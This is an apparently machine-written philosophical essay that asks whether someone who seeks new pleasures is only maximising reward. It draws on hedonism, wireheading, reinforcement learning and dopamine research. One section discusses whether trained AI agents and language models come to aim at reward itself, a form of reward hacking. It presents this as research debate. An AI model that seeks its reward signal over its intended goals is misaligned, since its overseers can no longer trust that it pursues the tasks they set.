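# Whether pursuing new pleasures is the same as maximising reward

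## The question and the ideas behind it

Philosophical hedonism, one of the oldest accounts of the good life, is the view that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly for the person who lives it. More recent theories of fun try to explain why some experiences are enjoyable and others dull, and give novelty and learning a large role. A sceptic can object to both that pleasure and fun are only the brain's way of registering reward, so anyone who seeks them is seeking a signal and should be content with a machine that produces it directly.

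Suppose a woman, Ruth, has spent most of her adult life looking for new pleasures. She has travelled in some forty countries, taught herself the accordion and then the oud, and made friends wherever she stayed long enough. She picks each journey and each instrument because she expects a pleasure unlike the earlier ones. A friend tells her that she is only chasing reward signals. According to the friend, something in her brain fires whenever things go well for her, she has learnt what sets it off, and her travel and music are a roundabout way of making it fire again, which an electrode in the right place could do directly.

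Some people hold this view about themselves. In *Why No Wireheading?*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer muflax (2011) described all wanting as "anticipating and achieving rewards". By this account, muflax predicts which actions will bring a rewarding feeling, does them, and drops them if the feeling fails to come. If something muflax wanted brought no such feeling, muflax would blame a bad prediction rather than conclude that the thing had mattered for its own sake. In the post, muflax asks other readers why direct stimulation of the brain's reward circuitry would be bad.

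In steps, the charge against Ruth is this:

1. Ruth aims only at pleasure.
2. Pleasure is a reward signal.
3. So Ruth aims at frequent, strong reward signals.
4. Whoever aims at frequent, strong reward signals should accept a device that supplies more of them.
5. So Ruth should accept the device.

The words "frequent" and "strong" first appear in line 3. To introduce them, the sceptic has to assume that a person who aims only at pleasure wants as much of it as possible, and that frequency and strength measure how much there is. Jeremy Bentham, the eighteenth-century founder of utilitarianism, would have been sympathetic to this, since he appears to have rated a pleasure in itself by its intensity and duration alone. John Stuart Mill would not have been, because he thought an intellectual pleasure was worth more than a bodily one of the same length and strength.

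Line 3 also has two readings. On the weaker one, Ruth is in fact after a reward signal, even if she has never heard of one, just as a cook who wants salt wants sodium chloride even if he knows no chemistry. On the stronger one, she would be satisfied with the signal however it came about. Line 4 is plausible only on the stronger reading.

### Pleasure, and two views called hedonism

Philosophers use "pleasure" for more than bodily enjoyment. Heathwood's survey *Hedonism* lists eating chocolate and getting high, but also falling in love, solving a problem, finding something out and reading a novel. In this broad sense, a pleasure is any experience that the person having it finds pleasant.

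Philosophers disagree about what all pleasures have in common. On felt-quality theories, an experience is a pleasure because of how it feels. Bramble (2016) defends this view in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, arguing that people want pleasures because they feel good and that rival theories get this explanation backwards. On attitudinal theories, an experience is a pleasure because the person likes it or wants to be having it. The main argument for attitudinal theories is that pleasures seem to have no feeling in common. Lying drowsily on a warm beach, for example, feels nothing like drinking a cold beer on a hot day. Bramble answers that people are poor judges of their own experience and could easily miss a feeling that all pleasures share.

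Whether pleasure is a feeling or an attitude affects what the sceptic's device must produce. If pleasure is a feeling, a machine might in principle produce that feeling and nothing else. If pleasure is an attitude, the machine must also supply something for the user to like, even if it is only a sensation. Some philosophers object to the attitude view because euphoria seems to be about nothing in particular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* also gives the reply that euphoria does have an object, though a vague one such as life in general.

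The name "hedonism" covers two claims that are easily confused. Hedonism about well-being is a claim about what is good for someone. In Bramble's version, any two beings who felt the same pleasures and pains must also be identical in every respect in which their lives as a whole went well or badly for them. Psychological hedonism is a claim about motives. Heathwood, leaving pain aside for brevity, defines it as the thesis that people only ever desire their own pleasure for its own sake, and desire anything else as a means to it.

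Bentham wrote in the opening sentences of his best-known book that pain and pleasure determine both what people do and what they ought to do. But a person can accept either claim and reject the other. Mill observed that some people enjoy their lives most when they pursue things other than enjoyment for their own sakes. A hedonist about well-being can agree, and can advise such people to stop thinking about pleasure and pursue something else. Conversely, people might never want anything but pleasure, and knowledge or friendship could still be good for them.

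Line 1 applies psychological hedonism to one person, so the evidence for it must be about Ruth's motives. Her opinions about well-being don't settle whether it is true, since she could be a convinced hedonist about well-being and still want to play the oud for its own sake. The word "only" is also essential to the charge, because the weak thesis that desires for pleasure often or always have some influence on behaviour is too weak to support it. Hardly anyone disputes that thesis, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

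Hedonists have historically argued from one of the two claims to the other. Epicurus, Bentham and Mill all reasoned, roughly, that pleasure is the good because it is what everyone pursues. Heathwood reports that almost everyone now rejects this argument, including hedonists. One problem is that psychological hedonism has apparent counterexamples, such as desires about what will happen after one's death. The argument also needs an unstated premise, that only what a person desires for its own sake is good for her. That premise belongs to a rival theory, on which a person's life goes well when she gets what she wants, so a hedonist who relies on it has conceded that pleasure is not fundamental.

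A sceptic who stops arguing from Ruth's motives can still say that if hedonism about well-being is true, and the device would give her more pleasure than her travels, then her life would go better on the device whatever she aims at. This argument does not depend on line 1 or line 2, but it works only against people who accept hedonism about well-being.

### Novelty and fun

An experience is new to Ruth, in the sense she cares about, when it differs in quality from everything she has experienced before. If Tuesday's bowl of soup tastes the same as Monday's, it is a different event but not a new experience in this sense. It also matters whether the thing or the pleasure is new. The fortieth old town she visits may be unfamiliar but please her exactly as the thirty-ninth did. An accordion she has owned for ten years may one day give her a pleasure she never had from it before.

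A theory of fun explains what makes activities enjoyable or interesting, and usually addresses whether we could run out of them. LessWrong's *Fun Theory* describes a field of that name concerned with how to design a future society that people would enjoy living in. Its contributors worry about boredom, particularly in greatly enhanced minds that have exhausted every challenge. They count pleasure as one of several requirements of a good life, along with love, learning and challenge. Other theories, from psychology and computer science, identify fun with learning progress, meaning improvement in someone's ability to predict or compress what she observes.

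Someone who lives by the LessWrong account believes she aims at more than pleasure, so line 1 as written does not describe her. To include her, the sceptic has to argue that love and challenge matter to her only because of the reward they bring.

### Signals and machines

In reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science where programs learn by trial and error, a reward is a number that the program receives at each step. The reward signal is the physical or computational event that carries the number, as distinct from whatever normally causes that event. If a chess program gets a point for every win, the win happens on the board and the reward signal is a change in the computer's memory. The sceptic supposes that brains contain something similar. When a friend arrives, the activity in Ruth's brain that registers the arrival as good is a separate event from the arrival itself.

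Philosophers have imagined two different devices for producing the second event without the first. An experience machine, which Robert Nozick described in 1974, gives its user any course of experiences, indistinguishable from real life. Ruth could seem to visit cities and meet friends without leaving a tank. A direct stimulator produces pleasure or a reward signal without any scenes, people or events. In *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone*, the forum writer lukeprog imagined scientists connecting a person's brain to a machine that gives maximal pleasure for the rest of a very long life, then launching both into deep space so that nobody can interfere.

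Wireheading means obtaining reward by acting directly on the reward channel instead of on the things the reward is meant to track. The Alignment Forum's *Wireheading* uses the term more loosely, starting with electrical stimulation of the brain and extending it to any method of getting the good feeling without the things people value, including cocaine, cigarettes and gambling. On the stricter definition, a direct brain stimulator counts as wireheading but an experience machine does not, because the user's brain responds to the machine's simulated surroundings in the ordinary way. The "device" in lines 4 and 5 could be either, and Ruth might accept one and refuse the other.

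### What the sceptic has to show

Line 1 holds if and only if Ruth desires nothing except her own pleasure and things she wants only because she expects pleasure from them. Heathwood gives the example of wanting to play a piano part just right. The player will enjoy getting it right, but it does not follow that she wanted it as a means to the enjoyment. The sceptic can reply that she would have given up the instrument long ago if it had never pleased her. Such stories are hard to assess because one can be told about almost any motive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that being able to tell such a story is no reason to believe it, and that a theory that can fit every possible choice may be impossible to test.

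Line 2 requires pleasure and the reward signal to be the same thing. Even if they usually occur together, a clear case of either without the other would refute it. *Are wireheads happy?*, another forum post, raises the possibility that an animal might do anything to get its stimulation back without enjoying it. muflax avoids this difficulty by using "reward" as shorthand for any enjoyable feeling. That makes line 2 true by definition, but it leaves open the interesting part of the claim, which is whether the enjoyable feeling is the same thing as the signal that trains behaviour.

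Line 4 requires that the device serve Ruth's aim better than any life without it and that she have no other reason to refuse. A critic therefore has to find either a part of the aim that the device leaves unserved or a reason to refuse that is unrelated to the aim. The argument also depends on what "should" means. If it means "should, given what she is after", the question is only whether the device is an efficient means. If it means "should, all things considered", the effects on other people matter too. Some hedonists count everyone's pleasure and not just the chooser's, and Ruth's friends would presumably miss her. Hedonism about well-being makes a narrower claim than line 5. According to the Oxford Uehiro Centre, it holds that a life on a machine is no worse for the person attached to it than a life in the real world with the same amount of pleasure.

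### Why new pleasures are a harder case

Ruth wants pleasures she has not had before. If she instead wanted as much pleasure as possible, of any kind, a device that found the strongest signal her brain could carry and repeated it indefinitely would look like a good offer, because the thousandth repetition would be worth as much to her as the first. But the device would not keep giving her new pleasures, because a repeated signal, even at full strength, is an experience she has already had.

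Hedonists can also take an interest in this. Bramble's defence of hedonism gives a central place to diversity in a person's pleasures. One reader of lukeprog's post argued that a machine delivering unvaried bliss would not provide the maximal pleasure promised, since maximal pleasure would have to include varied pleasures.

The sceptic can respond in three ways. He can suggest that familiar things please Ruth less each time, and that she looks for new ones only because they set off a stronger signal. A machine that kept the signal strong would then make the new ones unnecessary. He can also offer her an experience machine in place of the stimulator, with a programme that never repeats itself. Or he can have the stimulator produce the feeling of newness along with the pleasure. People occasionally have that feeling about a room they have known for years, so it can occur when nothing new is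 there.

He could even erase her memory each night and play her the same first evening in Lisbon every day. Every one of those evenings would be new relative to what Ruth remembers, but only the first would be new relative to the life she has actually had. Whether this would give her what she wants depends on which sense of "new" is meant.

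## What maximising reward means

The sceptic takes the word "reward" from reinforcement learning, where a learner acts in steps. At each step it is in some state, chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Its policy is the rule that sets how likely it is to choose each action in each state.

A learner that cared only about the next step would take 1 now over 100 later, so the theory counts future rewards too. The return is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

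G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Whether frequent modest rewards beat a rare strong one depends on how much the learner discounts later rewards. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, three rewards of 4 in a row add up to 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 = 10.84, which is more than a single reward of 10 now. If γ is 0.5, they add up to only 7.

The value of a state s, written V(s), is the return that a learner can expect if it starts in s and follows its policy. To maximise reward, in the strict sense, is to follow a policy whose value no other policy exceeds. The learner does not know the true values, so it keeps an estimate V̂(s) and corrects it by means of the prediction error:

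δ = r + γV̂(s′) − V̂(s)

Here s′ is the state the agent has just reached. The first two terms are the reward it received and its discounted estimate of the reward to come, and the last term is its estimate before the step. The error is positive when the result is better than the agent estimated.

### Reward and surprise come apart

Suppose a treat is worth 10 to Ruth, and at first she expects nothing from it. Nothing else follows the treat, so the error is the reward minus her expectation. After each serving, her expectation moves halfway to the reward.

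| Serving | Expectation | Reward | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 8.75 | 10 | 1.25 |

The reward is 10 at every serving, and the total grows as long as she keeps eating. The errors halve each time, so their total never exceeds 20, however many servings she has. To hold the error at 10, a device would have to serve treats worth 10, 15, 20, 25 and so on, and would eventually reach the strongest signal her brain can carry.

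So the phrase "frequent, strong reward signals" is ambiguous. A machine that repeats one treat for ever gives Ruth everything the sceptic says she wants if the signal carries the reward, but it produces almost no signal after a dozen servings if the signal carries the prediction error. This matters for brains because the firing of dopamine neurons, the signal people usually have in mind, seems to encode prediction errors.

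What would an agent that collected errors do? Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, studied one as a model of how people choose their goals. It maximises the expected discounted sum of future prediction errors, which Gershman writes as U. When one adds up the errors, every estimate appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign and cancels, except the first, which leaves

U(s) = V(s) − V̂(s).

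This holds as long as the estimates stay fixed, or change slowly, while the errors are being summed. In the short run, an agent that maximises expected error behaves exactly like one that maximises value, since it can't raise U without raising V. Their behaviour differs once the estimates have adjusted to the rewards. If reaching the end of a maze brings reward and the game goes on, an agent that maximises value will stay there or walk the winning path again and again. An agent that maximises expected error will lose interest, because it already knows how good the end of the maze is.

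Gershman also considers a mixture, wV + (1 − w)U, for an agent that wants some of each. If w is one quarter, the first serving of Ruth's treat is worth 10 to her, the second 6.25 and the third 4.375, with later servings approaching 2.5. This seems closer to most people's experience of a favourite dish than either pure case.

Ruth, with her forty countries, is collecting new kinds of pleasure rather than prediction errors. An error measures only how far the amount of reward differs from what she expected. Suppose she expects an evening in Tbilisi to be worth 8, and it is worth 8, though it is unlike any evening she has had. She gets a new pleasure and no error. If a waiter tells her that her usual soup has run out and then finds a last bowl, she gets a positive error from a taste she has known for years. New pleasures will often come with errors, since people predict unfamiliar things badly,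 but someone who wanted only the errors could also get them from familiar things by learning to expect less of them.

### Which claim the sceptic needs

"Ruth maximises reward" can mean three quite different things.

- It can describe her behaviour: there is some way of assigning rewards on which she does what a reward maximiser would do.
- It can explain how she came to behave this way: past rewards strengthened the habits and interests she now has.
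- It can state her aim: she wants the signal itself, and wants cities, instruments and friends only because they set it off.

Only the claim about her aim gives her a reason to accept the device. The evidence sceptics offer usually supports one of the other claims.

### Describing a goal as a reward

The boldest version of the descriptive claim is the reward hypothesis of Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. According to Sutton, one can think of every goal or purpose as the maximisation of the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives over time. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what a goal has to be like for this to be true. They begin with preferences. A history is a sequence of observations and actions, and a goal is a ranking of histories and of gambles between histories. They prove that a suitable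 reward exists if and only if the ranking meets five conditions:

1. Completeness. Of any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity. If she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C.
3. Independence. If she prefers A to B, she still prefers A when a coin toss might replace either of them with the same third thing.
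4. Continuity. If B lies between A and C in her ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
5. Temporal γ-indifference. Putting the same experience t in front of two histories multiplies the strength of her preference between them by a factor γ(t), from 0 to 1, that depends only on t.

The first four are the classical axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and they guarantee a utility function u, which scores whole histories. With u in hand one can already define a reward of a sort, namely the amount by which each new experience raises the utility of the history so far. To compute it, though, an agent would in general need a complete memory of that history. The fifth condition removes the need for memory. It guarantees a reward that depends only on the latest observation and action (a Markov reward), and the utility of a history that begins with t and continues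 with h is then

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

A wish for novelty breaks the fifth condition. Suppose Ruth starts in the hall of a house where the kitchen and the study open only onto the hall, and she wants to visit each room once. A trip to the kitchen and back brings a total reward of k, and a trip to the study and back brings s. The reward for a second trip is multiplied by a factor d between 0 and 1, which is the same for both rooms. She prefers kitchen-then-study to kitchen-then-kitchen, so k + ds must exceed k + dk, which means s must be larger than k. She also prefers study-then-kitchen to study-then-study, so k must be larger than s, and no pair of numbers can meet both requirements.

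The hall looks the same whether or not Ruth has been to the kitchen, but her preferences there differ. She is at first indifferent between the two rooms, but if a trip to the kitchen comes first, she prefers the study. This violates the fifth condition, because no multiplier turns a difference of zero into a preference. Adding a record of the rooms she has visited to the state solves the problem. The reward can then be 1 for entering a room that is not on the record and −1 for entering one that is. The number of possible records grows quickly, from four for two rooms to 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, for forty countries. A description of Ruth as a reward maximiser therefore has to include what she has already done, while a description of someone who simply likes kitchens can leave that out.

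Other goals fail for similar reasons. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that some tasks have no Markov reward. One is to walk across a grid always in the same direction, whichever direction that is, when the state records only the walker's position. Another is to take each of two actions in exactly one of two states. Any reward that makes both ways of doing this optimal also makes it optimal to take the same action in both states. Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies for small artificial environments, 200 for each setting they tried, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no matching reward. A state that records more can solve the problem, as it does in Ruth's house, so the result limits reward without memory more than reward in general.

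The older axioms also exclude some goals that people seem to have. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, point out that completeness rules out options a person cannot compare. If Ruth finds a walk on the beach neither better than breakfast, nor worse, nor exactly as good, no reward function represents her preferences. She might also want as much pleasure as possible, provided that the harm she expects to do to others stays below some level. Bowling and colleagues show that goals of this form can violate both independence and continuity. They also address the objection that people often choose inconsistently, as many psychological experiments have found, by distinguishing a goal from the behaviour that results from pursuing it. That distinction is fair, but it leaves open whether Ruth's actual choices fit a ranking that satisfies the axioms.

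Even if Ruth's preferences do fit a reward function, the sceptic has learnt very little about her, because the theorem constructs the numbers from her preferences. A mother who would give up every pleasure she has to keep her daughter safe can satisfy all five conditions. Her reward is high when her daughter is safe, so she maximises it even while making herself miserable. The number is not a feeling, and nothing in her head has to correspond to it. If Ruth would refuse every machine she was offered, her reward function gives a very low number to stepping into one, and she maximises her reward by staying out.

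In a short 2016 essay, Rich Sutton proposed that a system has a goal when an observer finds it useful to understand the system as having one. A thermostat could have a goal in this sense, but nobody would infer that holding a lighter under its sensor is the way to achieve that goal.

One feature of the framework seems to help the sceptic. When the reward comes from the agent's own observations, a history contains only what she observes and does. A week in Lisbon and a perfect imitation of that week count as the same history, so no ranking of histories can put one above the other. But this follows from how Bowling and colleagues set up the problem, and is not a finding about what people want. If Ruth knows that she is stepping into a machine, that step is also part of her history, and she can rank the history lower because of it. Bowling and colleagues also discuss a version in which the ranking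 belongs to a designer who may observe more than the agent does, and such a designer can prefer the real Lisbon.

### How past rewards shape a learner

The claim about Ruth's history has more content. Many learning programs adjust their own parameters after they act, by a rule roughly like this:

change in parameters = learning rate × reward × direction that makes the action just taken more likely

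A reward of 10 pushes the program ten times as far towards repeating what it did in that situation as a reward of 1. After training, the program maps situations to actions, and it can keep doing so if the programmer switches the reward off. Reward explains why the program acts as it does, but the program doesn't have to predict or consult reward when it acts.

AI safety researcher Alex Turner builds on this mechanism in his essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022). He argues that reward strengthens whatever thoughts and decisions led to it, and that these are mostly about the world. A man who enjoys a pizza with friends was probably thinking about the friends and the way to the shop, so the reward makes him more likely to act on such thoughts again. He would probably become a reward seeker only if he were already thinking about reward. Turner proposes testing whether an agent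 seeks reward by asking if it would reliably choose the reward without the pizza over the pizza without the reward.

Turner argues that selecting for high reward in training need not produce agents that want high reward, because training selects just as strongly for everything that goes along with reward. If an agent gets its reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then the training has also selected for reaching red objects. Similarly, natural selection favoured animals that left many descendants, but it produced people who want food, sex and company, and who often use contraception.

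Ruth's past has the same ambiguity. Whenever her brain registered that things were going well, there was also an unfamiliar city, or a tune she had finally got right, or a friend at the door. She could have been aiming at the signal or at any of these other things, and her history fits each possibility equally well. If past pleasure built her interest in the oud, the interest would never have formed without it, whatever she was aiming at when she practised. So the sceptic's observation that she would have dropped an instrument that never pleased her does not show that she was aiming at the signal. An offer of a direct stimulator may be the first time in her life that she could have the signal without the other things.

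The dispute over Turner's argument is still open. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on LessWrong, contrasts his view with that of the writer gwern, who argued that a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms do optimise for reward. The questioner asked for proofs, or failing that experiments, showing which algorithms do. The dispute is partly verbal, since an algorithm can adjust a policy to raise reward even if the resulting policy does not aim at it. But it is also about planning. Some programs imagine several courses of action, predict the reward of each and take the best, and these seem to aim at reward. People plan too, especially when a decision is important, as accepting a machine for life would be.

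Planning helps the sceptic less than this suggests, because planners differ in how they score an imagined future. One planner might score it by how strong her reward signal will be when she gets there, and she would accept the stimulator. Another might score it by how much she likes it now, as she imagines it. If she pictures herself motionless in a tank, with her oud in a cupboard and her friends gone home, she may dislike it very much, even though she knows the signal would be strong once she was inside. Reward may have trained both planners.

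Turner has also given up part of his case. In 2022 he assumed that a learner has no concept of reward early in training, and so has no thoughts about reward that training could strengthen. He later accepted that this assumption fails for language models, which have read about reward before they are trained with it. An adult who has read some neuroscience is in a similar position. By explaining every personal want in terms of the reward it brings, muflax may have become more of a reward-seeker. The sceptic would then be right about muflax but would have learned nothing about Ruth.

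Philosophers discussed the same inference, from how desires began to what they aim at, long before anyone wrote a learning program. In *The Methods of Ethics*, Henry Sidgwick wrote that even if people's earliest appetites were all for pleasure, this would have little bearing on whether adults now desire other things too. He thought it plain that they do.

### Wanting the thing and wanting the pleasure

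Writers on reinforcement learning often write as if the theory included the claim that a learner aims at reward. In *Three Dogmas*, Abel and colleagues quote the field's standard textbook, by Sutton and Andrew Barto, which describes a learner as "always trying to increase the amount of reward it receives". This may be literally true of a program that plans by predicted reward, but for most others it is shorthand for the direction in which training pushes them.

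In *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel*, the eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler discussed a similar claim about people, that every action comes from self-love because each desire is the person's own, and so is the pleasure of satisfying it. Butler allowed that anyone may use words this way, but they would then need new words for the difference between a man who coolly works out his own advantage and one who rushes into certain ruin to take revenge or help a friend. The descriptive claim about reward has the same defect. It is true of both men, so it doesn't show which of them Ruth resembles.

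Butler also had a positive argument. People enjoy eating food but not swallowing stones because, he said, they have an appetite for food and none for stones. The pleasure therefore depends on a prior appetite, and that appetite is for the food. He concluded that a person who desired nothing except her own happiness could not be happy, because happiness consists in satisfying desires for other things. If he is right, line 1 of the charge is false of anyone who enjoys her life as much as Ruth does.

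Butler's conclusion is too strong. Sidgwick, who was a hedonist about the good, found it curious that Butler treated as a necessary truth the exact opposite of what Mill thought too obvious to dispute. A hedonist can reply that food tastes good and stones do not, and that many pleasures don't satisfy any earlier desire. Ruth had no desire for the sound of an oud before she first heard one through an open window. New pleasures are the hardest cases for Butler, because nobody can have a specific desire for a quality she has never experienced. He could say that Ruth had a general curiosity about sounds, but she might have been thinking about something else when she heard the oud. Once the sound has pleased her, she may from then on want the pleasure itself.

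A narrower version of the argument still holds. Some pleasures consist in getting what one wanted, such as the pleasure of winning a game, playing a hard passage correctly or hearing that a friend has recovered. A person who did not care about the passage would not get this pleasure from playing it. So anyone who has such pleasures wants, or has wanted, something besides pleasure, and line 1 is false of her unless she wanted that thing purely as a means. The sceptic can still claim that she did, but he then has to explain why getting it delights her, since getting a mere means, such as a train ticket, seldom delights anyone.

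Butler also thought that self-love tends to defeat itself when it grows too strong. "Disengagement is absolutely necessary to enjoyment," he wrote, and he compared excessive self-love to over-fondness for a child, which does the child no good. Sidgwick argued that to get the most pleasure, a person must to some extent stop aiming at it. He called this the "Fundamental Paradox of Egoistic Hedonism", now usually known as the paradox of hedonism. For example, a musician who keeps checking whether she is enjoying the concert will enjoy it less.

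Sidgwick thought this made the pursuit of pleasure self-limiting in practice, but not futile. He saw no great difficulty in setting the aim aside for a while. He thought the greatest happiness generally comes from an "alternating rhythm", in which someone is absorbed in other things most of the time and thinks of her own pleasure now and then.

If Sidgwick is right, Ruth's absorption in her music does not show that the sceptic is wrong about her aim. She might have taken up the oud because she knew she would enjoy herself more if she forgot about enjoyment. The sceptic's electrode would remove that reason, because it would work whether or not she was thinking about pleasure. But her plan succeeds only if she comes to care about the music itself, and she would not stop caring about it when offered a shortcut. By then she may want to play the slow movement properly, which the electrode can't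 do for her.

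## Whether pleasure is a reward signal

Line 2 of the charge against Ruth is that pleasure is a reward signal. The signal could carry any of three quantities from reinforcement learning: the reward r, the prediction error δ, or the estimate V̂ of the reward still to come. Once Ruth expects her treat, eating it still gives her the reward but produces little or no prediction error, and V̂ falls as soon as she has eaten it. If pleasure is one of these quantities, it has to rise and fall with that quantity in every case.

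### What theories of pleasure imply

Bramble, in *The Role of Pleasure in Well-Being*, describes several versions of the felt-quality theory, which defines pleasure by how it feels. On one version, every pleasure contains the same distinctive feeling. On another, there are many such feelings, and a pleasure needs only one of them. Roger Crisp compares pleasures to colours. Red is not at all bluish, but red and blue are both coloured, and sounds are not. Shelly Kagan compares pleasantness to volume, a dimension along which sounds vary. All these definitions leave out how pleasure affects later behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning defines reward by its role in learning and choice. So if a felt-quality theory is true, line 2 would have to be a discovery, like the discovery that lightning is an electrical discharge, and the sceptic needs experiments to support it.

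The philosopher J. N. Findlay thought that felt-quality theories made people's attraction to pleasure a "gross, empirical accident", as if everyone happened to seek out loud noises. Bramble replies that people seek pleasure because they recognise that it is good. The sceptic can explain the attraction more simply, because on the sceptic's view pleasure is the signal that trains people to repeat things. This counts in favour of line 2 if pleasure does the training.

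The heterogeneity objection to these theories is that pleasures such as a warm beach and a cold beer seem to have no feeling in common. Bramble replies that people misjudge their own experience. He cites the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who sincerely looks for anger in himself while washing the dishes and mistakenly finds none, although his wife can see it in his face. Bramble also thinks that a feeling common to all pleasures would be hard to spot, because it would consist of many faint feelings scattered through an experience in different patterns. This is enough to keep the theory defensible, but it doesn't help the sceptic much, because if people can't pick the feeling out, researchers will have trouble showing that it coincides with a signal in the brain.

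Attitude theories explain pleasure in terms of what a person wants or likes. Richard Brandt held that an experience is a pleasure if the person wants it to continue. David Perry gives the counterexample of a walker who enjoys a garden's scent without wanting to linger. Heathwood's version avoids this by requiring only that, during the experience, the person wants it, for its own sake, to be happening. Bramble objects that people have pleasures they don't notice. He cites a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks who lost his sense of smell and only then realised how much smell had added to his enjoyment of books, people and the city. It is hard to see how he could have wanted each of those feelings if he was unaware of them.

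If Heathwood is right, a signal alone cannot be a pleasure, because a pleasure consists of an experience and a desire directed at it. A reward is only a number, and a 7 for a hot bath is the same as a 7 for a friend's recovery. This is a problem for the sceptic, who might say that the signal is the desire, because a desire is directed at something. Fred Feldman distinguishes pleasant sensations from attitudinal pleasure, which is being pleased about something. Ruth can be equally pleased about the bath and the recovery, but these are two different attitudes. The number could record how pleased she is, but not what she is pleased about.

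Timothy Schroeder's account in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) is much closer to reinforcement learning. He argues that pleasure represents a net increase in the satisfaction of a person's desires, relative to what she expected, which resembles a positive prediction error. He also argues that to want something is, roughly, for one's brain to treat it as a reward. This can explain why Ruth enjoyed hearing an oud through a window although she had never thought of wanting such a sound. Her brain may already have treated sounds of that kind as rewards.

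But in Schroeder's account the rewards are things like the sound of the oud, and pleasure is a sign of how Ruth is doing with respect to them. Similarly, the needle of a glider's variometer shows whether the glider is climbing or sinking. A pilot who wants to climb watches the needle closely, but she would gain nothing if somebody pushed it up with a finger. Ruth might still value pleasure for its own sake, as hedonists do, but that doesn't follow from pleasure being a signal.

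The theory most favourable to the charge is reflexive imperativism, which Luca Barlassina and Max Khan Hayward set out in *More of Me! Less of Me!* (2019). They hold that a pleasant experience has the content of a command for more of that same experience, and an unpleasant one has the content of a command for less. On this theory the demand for more is part of what pleasure is, so the sceptic doesn't have to add it in line 3. Perry's walker is a difficult case for them because she enjoys the scent but feels no pull towards more of it, though they could reply that people often disregard a weak command.

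Even this theory fits Ruth badly. It implies that the pleasure of her first evening in Lisbon is a command to have more of that evening, but she leaves for Tbilisi. Someone who seeks new pleasures spends much of her life acting against such commands.

### Electrodes

The psychologist James Olds was giving a rat quarter-second pulses of current through an electrode in its brain when he noticed that it kept returning to the place where it had received the last one, according to the National Academy of Sciences' memoir *James Olds* (1999). He and Peter Milner then tested whether rats would work for the current, and *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954) reported that it acted as a reward. Some of Olds's rats later pressed a lever for 24 hours without rest, as often as 5,000 times an hour, according to Macmillan's *Lever pressing for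 electrical stimulation to the brain*. The effect depended on the electrode's position. In one early experiment with 76 electrodes, rats stimulated themselves repeatedly at 36 of the sites and avoided stimulation at 11.

Rats pressed a lever that sent electric current to certain areas of their brains, which Olds called "pleasure centers" in the title of a 1956 article. The current made the rats press again, so it acted as a reward signal. The lever-pressing doesn't show whether the current felt good, and rats cannot tell us.

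Starting in the 1950s, the psychiatrist Robert Heath of Tulane University implanted electrodes in patients' brains and let some of them stimulate themselves. One man, patient B-19, pressed his button about 1,500 times in a three-hour session and protested when the experimenters took it away. Heath reported that the man felt pleasure, warmth and sexual arousal. The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Morten Kringelbach later questioned whether the electrode had given him much pleasure. They pointed out that it made him want to press again and want sex, as one would expect if it produced desire. Another of Heath's patients said that he seemed to be building up to an orgasm that never came, which he found frustrating.

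This evidence is too weak to settle the dispute. Heath had few patients, all of them ill, and most of what they said survives only in his reports. He was trying to change B-19's homosexuality, so he was hardly a neutral observer. Still, the frustrated patient kept pressing a button that did not satisfy him, and anyone who infers pleasure from pressing has to explain why he continued.

### Dopamine and prediction errors

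Electrodes excite many kinds of cell at once. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague described a more specific signal, the firing of midbrain neurons that release dopamine. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) summarises their findings in macaques. Between 55 and 80 per cent of the recorded neurons behaved like δ. They fired more when an unexpected reward, or a cue that predicted a reward, arrived. They did not change their firing when a fully expected reward arrived, and they fired less when an expected reward failed to come.

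Later experiments showed that the dopamine signal can cause learning. A rat that has learned that a light means food will normally learn nothing about a tone added to the light, because it already expects the food. When Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues made dopamine neurons fire artificially, rats did learn about the added cue. Dudhabhate and Costa consider the resemblance between dopamine signals and prediction errors one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience.

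They also think the field is probably moving towards a new theory. Some of the exceptions require only small changes to the standard model. For example, a modified version can account for the gradual rise in dopamine release as an animal approaches a reward that it fully predicts. Other exceptions are more serious. Dopamine neurons can respond when one reward replaces another of similar size. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (2025), Kauê Costa and colleagues present evidence that dopamine is critical to learning about events that are not rewarding. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (2025), Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues argue that some dopamine signals teach animals about their own actions without reference to value.

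A sceptic who identifies pleasure with dopamine firing would have to say that all these cases involve some pleasure, but the surprise of getting one drink instead of an equally good one need not be pleasant. The sceptic could restrict the claim to neurons whose firing follows reward, which are easiest to find in the pathway from the midbrain to the ventral striatum. But researchers have also tested directly whether dopamine in that pathway produces pleasure.

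### Wanting and liking

In the 1980s most researchers thought that dopamine produced pleasure. Robinson and Berridge (2024) recall in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* that they thought so too. Human infants, apes, monkeys and rats all lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. If dopamine produced the pleasure of sweetness, rats given a drug that blocks dopamine should lick their lips less at sweet tastes, but they licked them as much as before.

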